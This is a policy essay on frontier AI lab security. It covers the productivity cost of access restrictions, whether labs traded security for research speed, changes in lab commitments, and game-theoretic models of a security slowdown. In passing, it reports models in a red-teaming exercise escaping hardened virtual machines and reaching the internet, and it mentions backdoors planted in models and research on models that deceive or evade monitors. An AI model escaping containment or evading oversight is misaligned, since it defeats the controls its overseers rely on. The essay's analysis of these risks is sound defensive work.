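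The combined loss from separate measures is smaller than the sum of their individual losses. A measure that cuts productivity by 10% on its own adds a ninth to the time a piece of work takes. Nine such measures, each affecting different work, would double the time, halving productivity. This fits Brundage's view that companies can tolerate most measures individually but not all of them at once.

For researchers who mostly query the model and start training runs with standard scripts, it seems reasonable to guess that restrictions affect 5–20% of the work and make that part take one and a half to two times as long. These guesses imply a productivity loss of 2–17%. The affected share would be much larger under SL5 rules, which also affect web searches, software and conversations.

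### What the formula misses

The formula overstates the loss when researchers can do something useful while they wait, as they often can during an approval delay. If a rule doubles the time needed for a fifth of the work, but researchers fill half of the extra time with equally valuable work, the loss falls from 17% to 9%.

The formula understates the loss when researchers give up on experiments. A researcher who finds the approval process too tiresome may stop proposing experiments on the newest model and study an older one instead. That researcher's week would then include almost no time spent on restricted work and almost no delay, so the formula would give a loss near zero, even though the lab had lost every result that only the newest model could provide. The share f therefore has to be based on what researchers would do without the restrictions.

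Productivity losses from researchers leaving take longer to appear. If strict rules raised the share of researchers who leave each year from 10% to 15%, and each replacement lost half a year of useful work while learning the job, the lab would lose another 2.5% of its research time. Brundage worries about a larger, less likely effect, in which frustrated researchers could all join a nearby competitor or leave the country.

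The formula also measures researchers' output rather than the lab's overall progress. AI Lab Watch estimates that AI tools that made a company's employees ten times faster would only triple its overall progress, because computing power matters more than labour. If progress is proportional to a fixed power of researchers' speed, the exponent is log 3/log 10, or about 0.48. A 17% drop in researchers' output would then slow progress by about 8%, and a 50% drop would slow it by about 28%.

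The tripling is AI Lab Watch's rough guess, and slowing researchers down may not have the opposite effect of speeding them up. Slower researchers might choose their experiments more carefully and get more out of the same chips, or the chips might stand idle because nobody has the next experiment ready. But if computing power is the scarcer resource, security measures that use it up, such as monitoring, confidential computing and testing the defences, deserve more attention than they usually get. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes using its strongest models and a lot of computing power to attack its own training environments. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and to reach the internet. This testing was probably well worth doing, but it used chips that could have run research.

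### Security friction in other workplaces

Researchers have mostly used interviews and diaries to study how ordinary security rules affect office staff. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the actual and expected drawbacks of complying against the benefits. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people put up with security tasks until the effort reaches a threshold, after which they comply less. They call this limited tolerance a compliance budget and advise organisations to use it where compliance matters most.

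The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later studied its own staff. For *Authentication Diary Study*, Steves, Chisnell and colleagues (2014) asked volunteers to record every time they had to prove their identity over the same 24 hours, for example by typing a password or showing a badge, and then interviewed them. *The Great Authentication Fatigue* (Sasse, Steves and colleagues, 2014) reports that the 23 people who handed in diaries recorded 528 such events, an average of 23 each, with individual totals from 4 to 40. Something went wrong in 48 of the events (9%), most often because of a mistyped password.

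The logins took little time. Sasse and colleagues estimated, from standard times for typing and remembering, that entering a password that met the rules took ten seconds. At that rate, 23 logins take less than four minutes, about 0.8% of an eight-hour day. But participants complained more about losing their train of thought than about the time logging in took. Some logged in and then couldn't remember what they had wanted to do. If they also lost a minute of concentration with each login, the total would rise to 27 minutes, or nearly 6% of the day.

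Sasse and colleagues cite task-switching research which found that an interruption can reduce concentration for 20 to 30 minutes, but they did not measure how much work their own participants completed. Steves and colleagues found that frustration rose with the number of items a login required, from an average rating of 1.58 for one item, such as a password, to 2.36 for four. Logins that required four items also went wrong 36% of the time, compared with 8% for those that required one.

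The interviews are more informative than the numbers about how people adapt. Computers at NIST locked after 15 minutes of inactivity, so some staff kept moving the mouse. Others saved up tasks so they only had to log in once. Several refused agency laptops because of the extra passwords, so when they travelled, colleagues waited days for their replies. One participant described having an idea at home in the evening and leaving it until the next day because logging in was too much trouble. Some said they had dropped innovative ideas to avoid "the battle with security".

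Staff also got around the rules in ways that weakened security. Sasse and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 32 employees of two organisations kept diaries for a week, and give figures for 15 of them. Nine of those 15 admitted writing passwords down. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees, found that people broke security policies partly because they thought the policies conflicted with productive work. The NIST participants took security seriously, so a lab can't assume that loyal and well-informed staff will follow every rule.

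These studies don't provide a percentage that a frontier lab could use. The NIST diary study covered one day at one agency, and its volunteers may have been unusually annoyed by passwords. Participants were confused about what to record, and one included unlocking a car. The study had no comparison group with lighter rules. However, 13 of the 23 participants were researchers in computer science or a related field, so they resembled AI researchers more than most office workers do. The burden was only passwords and badges, which is mild compared with asking for permission before each experiment.

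A lab that measures its own productivity loss also needs to count workarounds. Researchers who need approval for each session might keep a session open all day, request broader permissions than they need, or copy recordings to a machine with looser rules. The lab would then measure a small loss because researchers were bypassing the restriction, even if following it would have slowed them down much more.

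### Whether safety research loses more

Some safety researchers expect strict security to slow their own work more than capabilities research, the work of making models more powerful. They argue that because there is no good general theory of how advanced models behave, researchers have to learn about the newest model by experimenting on it, such as by training it in different ways to see how it responds or looking for holes in the systems that monitor it. This is especially true of AI control, the design of safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to defeat them, and of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise models whose work people can't easily check.

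Safety research needs many people to run many kinds of experiments on the strongest model, which security rules are meant to prevent. Capabilities researchers can often develop a method on small models and move to the largest one only when it works. But a safety researcher who wants to know whether the newest model deceives its users learns much less from a small model that isn't capable enough to deceive them.

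Much safety research only requires querying the model. A researcher can measure how often a model lies, refuses or cheats on a test without access to its weights, and can test a monitoring system by sending it transcripts. Capabilities research, however, depends on training, which Thiergart and colleagues put inside the weight enclaves along with fine-tuning and interpretability. The people who train the strongest model would therefore face the same restrictions as those who study its internals.

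The comparison therefore depends on how each group spends its time. The shares in this table are guesses, chosen to show how the result varies if restricted work takes twice as long.

| Type of research | Main access needed | Share of work affected | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests of behaviour | Queries | 5% | 5% |
| New training methods, mostly on small models | Direct access at full scale only | 20% | 17% |
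| Safety training of the newest model | Fine-tuning interface | 40% | 29% |
| Interpretability of the newest model | Direct access | 60% | 38% |
| Training methods at full scale | Direct access | 60% | 38% |

On these numbers, a safety team that did only behavioural tests and interpretability would lose more productivity than a capabilities team working mostly on small models if over 36% of the safety team did interpretability, and less if fewer did.

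However, an interface only helps researchers who are allowed to query the model. Brundage's claim that almost all uses don't require direct access is about the weights, while the safety researchers also worry about who may use the newest model and for what. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model's outputs as assets to protect in their own right, because a rival could use them to train a copy. A lab that followed this reasoning would also limit queries, and outside testers would probably lose access first.

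Some other restrictions probably hurt capabilities research more. Compartmentalisation most affects the staff who develop training methods, because a lab can publish many safety findings, or share them internally, without helping a rival train a better model. OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 also limited capabilities work heavily, because its largest planned training run stayed on hold while some smaller runs and evaluations went ahead. However, a lab worried only about theft might have chosen differently, and the September pause stopped evaluations too.

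AI Lab Watch claims that computing power limits progress more than labour does. This may be less true of safety research, much of which consists of many small experiments. If both points are right, the same loss of researchers' time would harm safety research more than capabilities research, where computing power matters more. This is speculative, because some safety work, such as retraining a frontier model, also uses a lot of computing power.

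The argument is convincing for interpretability and for experiments that retrain the newest model. It is weak for behavioural testing, as long as researchers can still query that model freely. Whether safety research as a whole loses more depends on how much of it falls into each group, and no lab has published that breakdown.

### A study that could settle it

A lab could measure the loss by applying a new access rule to a randomly chosen half of its researchers and comparing the output of the two halves. But researchers differ so much that few labs could spare enough people for this design. If the standard deviation of output is 40% of the average, a study would need about 250 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% loss.

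Comparing researchers with themselves would require far fewer participants. Each person would work under the strict rules for some periods and the ordinary rules for others, in random order. If the correlation between people's output in one period and the next is 0.8, about 50 people would be enough. The study would need more people if whole teams had to switch together, which may be necessary because colleagues share code and help each other.

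Removing protections from the strongest model for an experiment would be reckless. The lab could instead add strict rules to an older, less closely guarded model, so that the experiment would only increase security. This would show how much the rules reduce productivity in general, but not the loss specific to restricting access to the newest model. To measure that, the lab could introduce the next planned restriction on the newest model team by team, in random order. Labs already phase in new controls, so randomizing the order would take little extra effort.

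Each period of strict or relaxed access would have to last longer than a typical project. If the periods were short, researchers would save the experiments affected by the rules for the relaxed weeks, which would make the rules look more harmful than they are. The lab should also report the first month separately, because people lose more time while they are still learning a procedure.

Experts who don't know which rules applied could grade the results for usefulness, since researchers might respond to the rules by running easier experiments, and a count of completed experiments would miss that. A short daily diary, modelled on NIST's, could record what people did while they waited and which ideas they dropped. The diary could be digital, like the wearable one used in *A Study of Authentication in Daily Life*, which found that 3–12% of legitimate attempts to authenticate failed across many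 methods. The study also gives an example of feeding participants' logs into a simulation. Before imposing a different approval rule, a lab could do the same with a year of its own access requests to estimate how long people would have waited under it.

A lab would have to report the results separately for interpretability, behavioural testing, safety training and capabilities research, because an average over the whole lab could hide a severe loss in a small group. If it didn't want to reveal how much research it does, it could publish only the percentage changes and the number of workarounds it found.

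## Whether the labs chose research speed over security

Several people who worked at the labs, or interviewed their staff, believe that managers rejected protections to avoid slowing research. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known accusation in essays he published in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. He had joined the company in 2023 to work on superalignment, its name for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

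### What Aschenbrenner claimed

Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that the leading American labs "treat security as an afterthought". He adds that most of them had rejected even basic measures "if they have any cost or require any prioritization of security". By basic measures he means the practices of secretive hedge funds or the protection Google gives its customers' data, not the isolated data centres and security clearances that he thinks labs will need later. On hard choices, he says, "startup attitudes and commercial interests prevail over the national interest".

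Aschenbrenner had worked at only one of these labs, OpenAI. He gives his first-hand evidence in an interview with Patel on the podcast episode *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, released with the essays. He says that when he raised security at OpenAI, people told him it was the company's top priority, but that whenever basic measures required serious resources or trade-offs, OpenAI did not prioritise them. This directly supports his claim about commercial interests, though only for OpenAI. As an alignment researcher, he may also not have known everything the security team was doing.

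For the other labs, he relies on documents and what people told him. He notes that Google DeepMind put itself at level 0 on its own security scale of 0 to 4, although he thinks Google probably has the best security of any AI lab. He also cites the US indictment of a Google engineer who copied AI code into Apple Notes, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them without setting off an alarm. Both are good evidence of weak security, but neither shows why it was weak. Other evidence is hearsay, such as friends' reports that the Chinese company ByteDance tried to recruit almost everyone named on a Google paper. He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who says China downloads the labs' research every night but calls this an assumption. None of this shows a lab other than OpenAI turning down a security measure because of its cost, so the evidence he gives doesn't establish his claim about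 "most" labs.

The accusation is also less about weights than about training methods. Aschenbrenner thought stealing GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the method used to train it. He was more worried about the methods, which he said thousands of people across the labs knew, with almost no background checks. He wanted labs to start work on protecting weights in 2024 because the hardware and data centres needed would take years to develop. A manager who guarded GPT-4's weights lightly could have agreed with him about their value and disagreed only about how early to start that work.

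### The memo and the dismissal

In 2023, Aschenbrenner wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or important methods. He told Patel that the colleagues and leaders who read it mostly found it helpful. After a major security incident at OpenAI a few weeks later, which he does not identify, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board apparently pressed the company's leaders about security, and the leaders were unhappy with him. Human resources gave him an official warning, and he says someone there told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

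The following spring a lawyer questioned Aschenbrenner about his views on security and his loyalty to the company, and OpenAI then fired him for leaking. He had shared a brainstorming document on safety and security with three outside researchers. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner says that staff often shared such documents and that he had removed sensitive details. He also says OpenAI told him that he would have received only a warning if he had not already been warned over the memo.

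OpenAI disputes Aschenbrenner's account. A spokesperson said his security concerns, including those he took to the board, "did not lead to his separation", according to Goldman's (2025) profile of him in *Fortune*. The spokesperson also disagreed with many of his claims about the company's security. Woo and Palazzolo had reported the leak charge before his interview, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, citing a person with knowledge of the matter, so OpenAI did not invent it in response to the interview. But the charge doesn't rule out his claim that the memo made the punishment harsher. The written warning and any notes from the dismissal meeting could show who is right, but neither side has published them.

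Even a full account of the dismissal would not show whether the memo was right, because a company can fire somebody for a genuine leak or treat a critic badly regardless of how good its security is. The memo itself would be more useful, since outsiders could compare the measures it proposed with those OpenAI adopted later.

Aschenbrenner had incentives both to criticize the labs' security and to stay quiet. He launched a hedge fund alongside the essays, and by October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, much of it in companies that profit from the growth of AI. The attention the essays drew probably helped him raise money, but the fund doesn't depend on labs having poor security. He also has a personal reason to present himself as the employee who was right. But he told Patel that he gave up equity worth close to a million dollars rather than sign an agreement that could have limited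 what he said about OpenAI.

Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team, partly supports this account. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). However, he was complaining about safety in general and did not mention theft of weights.

### Other accounts from inside and around the labs

Gladstone AI, which advises US federal agencies, collected accounts from several labs in an investigation coordinated with the State Department. The Washington Times (2024) published some of its findings in the same month as Aschenbrenner's essays. Gladstone's founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, described staff who worked on their laptops at Starbucks and others who ran AI experiments on laptops without proper supervision. They would not name the labs.

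One of their stories suggests an explanation other than speed. A security official at a lab reportedly told a colleague not to worry about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the lab's had appeared. Thieves don't need to publish what they steal, so the reasoning was poor, but the official misjudged the threat rather than deciding to accept it. Edouard Harris heard the story from an insider who was repeating someone else's conversation.

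The State Department said Gladstone's work was one of many sources and did not represent the government's views. Google DeepMind replied that safety had always been central to its work, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the newspaper.

Harris and Harris gave more detail in a later study, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). They interviewed more than 100 specialists, though these included special forces operators, lawyers and data centre executives as well as lab staff. Former insiders told them that poor controls at many labs originally came from "a cultural bias towards speed over security". A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone reach the company's most valuable weights and copy them unnoticed. According to the researcher, security teams and managers knew about the flaws but left them unfixed for months. The researcher did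 not know whether OpenAI had fixed them since.

If true, this is stronger evidence than a general complaint about culture, because it concerns specific flaws that managers knew about. But neither OpenAI nor an independent investigator has confirmed it, and the published version leaves out the technical details. A slow repair could also mean the security team was overloaded.

Harris and Harris think most executives underestimate how good foreign spies are. One former OpenAI researcher disagreed with them about that company. The researcher guessed, without claiming direct knowledge of the leaders' thinking, that they knew China had probably penetrated OpenAI and did not care. The government would punish them lightly at most, the researcher reasoned, while better security might make them lose the race.

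Some of Gladstone's other claims are hard to accept without confirmation. Insiders told its investigators between 2022 and early 2024 that foreign states regularly stole leading models' weights, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft. Gladstone also advises the government on AI and recommends that the government take a larger role, so Gladstone has an interest in the labs looking unable to protect themselves. Its insiders and Aschenbrenner may have known one another and discussed the same incidents, so it is unsafe to count them as separate witnesses. Harris and Harris acknowledge that most labs had improved somewhat since their first investigation.

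Miles Brundage is less critical of the companies. He led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until resigning in October 2024, according to The Next Web, so he knew the company from the inside but did not work in its security department. In an essay written a few months later, Brundage says companies are gradually tightening security and doing the most "they think they can afford". He thinks they are right to consider the cost while competition is so close, but that they may invest too little, because a theft that never becomes public might harm users and the country without hurting the company.

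Brundage adds that even fairly standard requests, such as using a company phone or two-factor authentication, annoy employees. Aschenbrenner blames the labs' leaders, but some of the resistance apparently came from the staff whose work the measures would interrupt. A manager who feared that researchers would leave could reject even a rule that would take them only a few minutes a day.

Nevo had wider access to experts through the RAND study but was more cautious about motives. In August 2024 Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the labs had not fully put their weights under central control, which means that a lab knows where every copy is, decides who may open it and blocks simple copying. Nevo thought the companies were interested in central control and working towards it, but would not discuss any of them individually. In May 2025 Thiergart said that some weights were still on researchers'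 laptops, which supports Nevo's account, but did not name the labs either.

Nevo also called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" and partly blamed the rush to market. For example, makers of graphics chips usually release their built-in software without an outside audit, and the documentation for some widely used training tools warns against using them where security matters. In this case the preference for speed is industry-wide, so a lab that put security first would still have to work with these products or replace them.

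### What the labs say about the cost

The labs acknowledge in their own documents that security has drawbacks. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) defended a tiered approach, in which protection rises with a model's risk, as a way to balance reducing risk against "fostering access and innovation". It recommended that the whole field meet a minimum security level for each dangerous capability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) again describes the framework as enabling Google's innovation as well as managing severe risks.

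Google DeepMind also says that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them, according to ConductAtlas. Simple arithmetic supports this claim, though it also suits a company that doesn't want to move first. Suppose three labs have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 27%. If one lab cuts its own risk to 1%, that chance falls only to 20%, but if all three do, it falls to 3%. A lab that acts alone would bear the whole slowdown for a small part of the possible gain in public safety, though it would also protect its own work from rivals.

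Anthropic used similar reasoning when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The older policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new capability level and the required protections weren't ready. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. By July 2026 the policy's contents page listed an appendix entitled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

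This is the clearest case of a lab saying that competition limits what it will promise. Anthropic presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, according to thezvi, and many now expect it to make some effort but do nothing that would much interfere with its business plans. Both could be accurate. A company may sincerely believe the world is safer when it stays in the lead, but that belief also gives it a reason to reject almost any measure that slows it more than its rivals.

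OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a stricter rule on paper. If a model has reached "Critical" capability in one of the areas the company tracks, or OpenAI expects it to, the model needs additional safety and security controls during development, even if the company never releases it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which quotes the rule, objects that OpenAI is vague or silent about which security measures it would add and when. Under the rule, security may therefore delay research, but OpenAI decides by how much. In the summer of 2026, the company accepted long delays when it moved its most capable models into stricter research environments.

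### Which commitments changed

In 2025 and 2026, labs sometimes loosened their security promises without removing any controls, and sometimes added controls without promising to keep them.

| When | Company | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From January 2025 | OpenAI | Faster tightening of internal security | Controls raised |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Recommended security level for each dangerous capability | Recommendation raised |
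| 2025 | OpenAI | Dismissals on the insider-risk team | Unclear |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3 controls activated, with more insiders excluded from the standard | Controls raised, promise narrowed |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Commitment to pause dropped | Promise loosened |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | "Security Level 2+" standard added | Commitment raised |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Fewer accounts with standing access to weights | Controls raised |
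| August–October 2026 | OpenAI | Stricter research environments and two pauses | Controls raised, research delayed |

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April update, calls the new standard an improvement but criticises the framework for still relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

Missed deadlines are harder to find than loosened promises, partly because the companies set few dates. In April 2026 Anthropic recorded two goals on its safety roadmap as met, including launching research projects it calls moonshots. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the roadmap's security section shows that the company's present protection falls short of where it wants to be in about a year. It should be clear by mid-2027 whether Anthropic has kept to that schedule.

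Zafar, in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had fired some members of its insider-risk team, which worked to stop employees from passing weights and other secrets to outsiders. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals and said it was adapting to a wider range of threats as it grew. Zafar does not say how many people left or how many the company hired in their place. The dismissals would suggest that OpenAI cared less about theft if it simply shrank the team, but the opposite if it replaced generalists with specialists in foreign espionage. The second explanation fits with OpenAI's tightening of its other controls in the same year.

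Anthropic's lapses in the spring of 2026 are similarly ambiguous. An unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched its limited release. A badly configured publishing system had already revealed the model's existence, and the company also exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. *Closing the AI Security Gap* takes these as signs of low baseline security. But stricter checks on contractors and published files would hardly have slowed anyone's experiments, so the lapses are weak evidence about whether Anthropic sacrificed security for research. They could have happened because the company was growing too fast to check everything.

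### Three explanations for the same facts

The accusation that labs "chose speed" implies that managers knew a security measure was available, believed the weights needed it, and rejected it because it would slow research or products. Security could also have been weak because the labs lacked the tools and staff for the protection they wanted, or because they judged that the models they had at the time were not worth guarding more closely.

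Staff accounts are weak evidence of whether management chose speed over security or was only short of security engineers. A researcher whose request for better security is refused does not always know why. Suppose that disappointed staff have an 80% chance of saying "management put speed first" if it did, and a 60% chance if management was only short of engineers. Starting from even odds, one such account raises the probability of a deliberate choice to 57%. Three independent accounts raise it to 70%, but if all three people are repeating the same office conversation, it stays near 57%. The people Gladstone interviewed anonymously could therefore all be truthful without their accounts establishing the motive.

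A shortage of tools best explains why the labs lacked the very strongest protection, which they could not have obtained by accepting slower research. In 2024, SL5 was out of reach and confidential computing was not ready. Early in 2025, Brundage wrote that confidential computing still could not handle production-size models. Even Aschenbrenner thought that protection against a determined state would require new hardware, several years and government help.

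A shortage is a much less convincing explanation for the lack of basic measures. Two-factor authentication and company phones require no new technology. Nevo's first recommendation was central control of the weights, which RAND thought labs could achieve within about a year. Aschenbrenner points to quantitative trading firms, which keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour of conversation. OpenAI introduced many ordinary controls within about a year of his dismissal, so it could probably have introduced some of them earlier.

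The labs could also afford stronger security, at least by 2026. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March of that year and Anthropic at $380 billion in February. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the companies spent the capital they raised mainly on computing power. Experienced security engineers may still have been hard to find, but a lab can also be short of them because it chose to delay hiring.

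The third explanation, that managers saw little need to protect the models of the time, has more support than the public argument suggests. Aschenbrenner agreed that GPT-4's weights were not very valuable to a foreign state. He also describes lab staff who smirked when he raised security, but agreed that "we'll all be in a bunker" one day. They apparently expected to need strong security later. If he is right about how long it takes to build, they seriously misjudged when to start. DeepMind's tiers and OpenAI's rule for Critical models make the same idea policy by requiring stronger protection for more dangerous models.

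The labs' actions in 2025 and 2026 mostly fit this explanation. Anthropic activated stronger controls with a more capable model, and OpenAI accepted its longest delays when its models became dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI stopped work on its best models, which it would have been least willing to do if it had put speed above everything else. But its main worry that summer was that the models would break into outside systems, so the pauses are weaker evidence of how much it would give up to prevent theft.

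Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause is the main exception. The company loosened the promise as its models were becoming more dangerous, and said it did so because it might fall behind. Anthropic chose speed, but the decision concerned what it would do in a future emergency and removed no existing protection.

The explanations therefore seem to apply to different measures. Labs could not have had the strongest protections in 2024 however much they spent, but they could have had the basic ones. They didn't, probably because they were impatient and thought the threat was small. The available accounts do not show how much each reason contributed. Nearly all the specific testimony comes from people who worked at OpenAI, and the balance may have been different at other labs.

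### Evidence that would tell them apart

The most useful evidence would be the labs' records of proposed security measures that managers rejected or postponed, because each explanation predicts a different pattern in those records.

| Evidence | Choice of speed | Shortage of tools or staff | Low value placed on current weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected measures | Mostly those that slow researchers | Mostly those that need specialists or new hardware | Mostly those aimed at states, until models improve |
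| Requests to hire security staff | Managers refuse them | Managers approve them, but posts stay empty | Managers postpone them |
| Known flaws | Wait longer than product faults of the same size | Wait about as long | Wait longer only on models thought harmless |
| A new tool that works but slows research slightly | Stays unused | Comes into use quickly | Comes into use with the next dangerous model |

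The two flaws that the former OpenAI researcher described would make a good test of whether the company chose research speed over security. If engineers took four months to start repairs that needed three days, but fixed equally difficult product faults within a week, a shortage of engineers would be a weak excuse. If product faults also waited four months, the company was probably just overstretched. OpenAI would have the dates in its internal records.

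Estimates that managers wrote before each decision would help show whether they put speed first or thought the threat was small. If a manager wrote in 2023 that a stolen model would be worth little to China, and left it lightly guarded, the light security reflected that judgement. A manager who wrote that it would be worth billions, but still rejected a security rule because it would delay a release by a week, chose speed. Explanations given years later are less reliable because managers know by then which explanation makes them look better.

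An outside reviewer could collect such records without publishing any secrets. The security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic that the *Financial Times* covered in December 2026 were about how vulnerable the companies were. A reviewer who also asked when each company first considered a missing security measure, and why it waited, could begin to explain how they became so vulnerable.

Confidential computing offers a test that requires less cooperation. On the newest chips, it barely slows well-configured inference, so a lack of tools is becoming a poor explanation for serving a model without it. It still slows training enough to make a manager hesitate. If a lab soon protects the models it serves but not its training runs, which produce equally valuable weights, it will be much harder to argue that speed played no part in the decision.

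## Whether the slowdown is worth accepting

Security is worth a slowdown only if it protects more than the slower research loses, so a lab that chose speed over security may have chosen well. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner gives two reasons to accept the slowdown. The first is that slowing down would hurt a single lab against its rivals, but can still serve the country if every lab does it. The second is that labs that tighten security early will lose less time than labs that wait until the government forces them to.

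### One lab's loss and the country's gain

Aschenbrenner calls the labs' position a "tragedy of the commons". A lab that accepts a 10% slowdown (his illustrative figure) on its own falls behind the others, but if all the labs accept it, none falls behind another and the country keeps its secrets.

A payoff table shows when this reasoning holds. Suppose two equally advanced labs each decide whether to tighten security. A lab that tightens loses 1 unit from slower research, and if the other lab doesn't tighten, it also loses 3 units of business to that lab. If both tighten, each also gains 2 units because foreign rivals can no longer steal from either. If only one tightens, neither gets this gain, because the labs know much the same things and a thief can steal them from the lab that didn't tighten.

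| | Lab B tightens | Lab B stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A tightens | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −4, B gets 3 |
| Lab A stays open | A gets 3, B gets −4 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Lab A and Lab B each do better by staying open, whatever the other does. Both therefore stay open and get 0, although each would get 1 if both tightened access. This is a collective-action problem, and a binding rule that made both tighten would leave them better off.

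With other numbers, the labs would face a different problem. If the faster lab could take business worth only 0.5, a lab whose rival had tightened would get 1 by tightening too and 0.5 by staying open. The labs would then need to trust each other, but nobody would have to enforce a rule. If protecting its own work were worth more than 4 to a lab whatever its rival did, it would tighten alone. War on the Rocks (2025) describes a similar argument from some opponents of regulation, that firms already have strong incentives to prevent Chinese domination and technical catastrophes.

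The labs might also gain too little from security to want it even if they acted together, while the country gains a lot. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in a model for use in wartime. The backdoor doesn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little reason to pay for protection.

The original table is plausible because the labs are only months apart, as Brundage noted, so a slower lab could lose customers quickly. According to Lawfare, frontier labs have suggested a coordinated slowdown in development while acknowledging that none could bring it about alone. That is consistent with a collective-action problem, though a company that prefers not to slow down also has a reason to say it can't bring about a slowdown alone.

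Labs would find it hard to keep an agreement if they couldn't see each other's security. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that agree to slow their research to reduce the risk of disaster. In the model, cheating becomes more attractive the longer a firm's internal progress stays hidden, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Suppose the labs in the payoff table choose again every quarter, value each quarter 10% less than the one before, and both abandon security for good once one catches the other cheating. Keeping the agreement is then worth 10 units in total. Cheating is worth about 8 if the rival finds out after three quarters, but more than 10 if discovery takes a year. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab enforces its access rules, so an agreement would probably need inspectors.

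### Whether 90% speed beats full speed with leaks

A country's edge is the difference between its speed of progress and its rival's. If a rival moves at 80% of the leader's speed, a 10% slowdown halves the leader's advantage, from 20 percentage points to 10. Aschenbrenner instead counts all of the leader's remaining speed as its edge when he argues that the United States would clearly do better to keep 90% of its speed as a national edge than to let rivals steal everything and keep 0%.

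A simple model takes this into account. Let the leader's speed be 1 and the rival's own speed, without any stolen help, be r. Security slows the leader by s. Through leaks, the rival picks up a share of the leader's speed advantage, q without security and q′ with it. The lead then grows at these rates:

without security: (1 − r)(1 − q)

with security: (1 − s − r)(1 − q′)

The table assumes that security slows the leader by 10% and cuts the leaked share from 50% to 10%.

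| Rival's own speed (r) | Lead growth without security | Lead growth with security | Largest slowdown worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 22% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 4% |

Setting the two rates equal gives the last column, s = (1 − r)(q − q′)/(1 − q′). Security is worth a larger slowdown when the rival is slower and the leaks are worse. If the rival would otherwise steal everything (q = 1), the break-even slowdown is 1 − r, so Aschenbrenner's claim holds whenever the slowed leader is still faster than its rival.

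Security changes the lead only slightly in the middle of the table. A growth rate of 0.18 means the leader gains 0.18 months on its rival each month. At r = 0.7, security therefore adds about 11 days of lead a year, and at r = 0.8 it takes away about four.

The right row is also hard to identify, because a rival that keeps up may be fast or may be stealing. A lead that grows at 0.15 fits either a rival that has a speed of 0.5 and picks up 70% of the leader's advantage or one that has a speed of 0.8 and picks up 25%. The leader should accept a slowdown of up to 33% against the slower rival, but only about 3% against the faster one. Public comparisons of American and Chinese models can't distinguish these cases, though evidence from counterintelligence might.

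The slowdown s also measures lost progress by the lab, not lost output by its researchers. AI Lab Watch roughly estimates that a 10% drop in researchers' output would slow progress by only about 5%. Security would then be the better choice even at r = 0.8, with the lead growing at 0.135 instead of 0.10.

This model describes a steady leak of know-how. A theft of weights is a single event, so it has to be modeled with a probability. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, the rival's own speed is 0.8 and no methods leak. After a year, the lead is 8.4 months without security and 7.2 months with security that slows the leader by 10%. Suppose also that a theft at the end of the year would erase the lead, and that security cuts the probability of theft from 20% to 5%. The expected lead is then 6.7 months without security and 6.8 months with it. If the probability without security were only 10%,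 the expected lead without it would be 7.6 months, and the slowdown wouldn't be worth accepting.

A 20% chance of theft each year looks high for a crime with no publicly confirmed case, but the weights are becoming more valuable. Aschenbrenner's greatest fear is that China will steal a model that can automate AI research and use it to speed up its own research. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) found that theft of weights or methods was common in every game. Players who had neglected security often learned late in the game that their progress might have been for nothing. People in a game risk nothing by spying, so this is better evidence that theft is tempting than that it would succeed.

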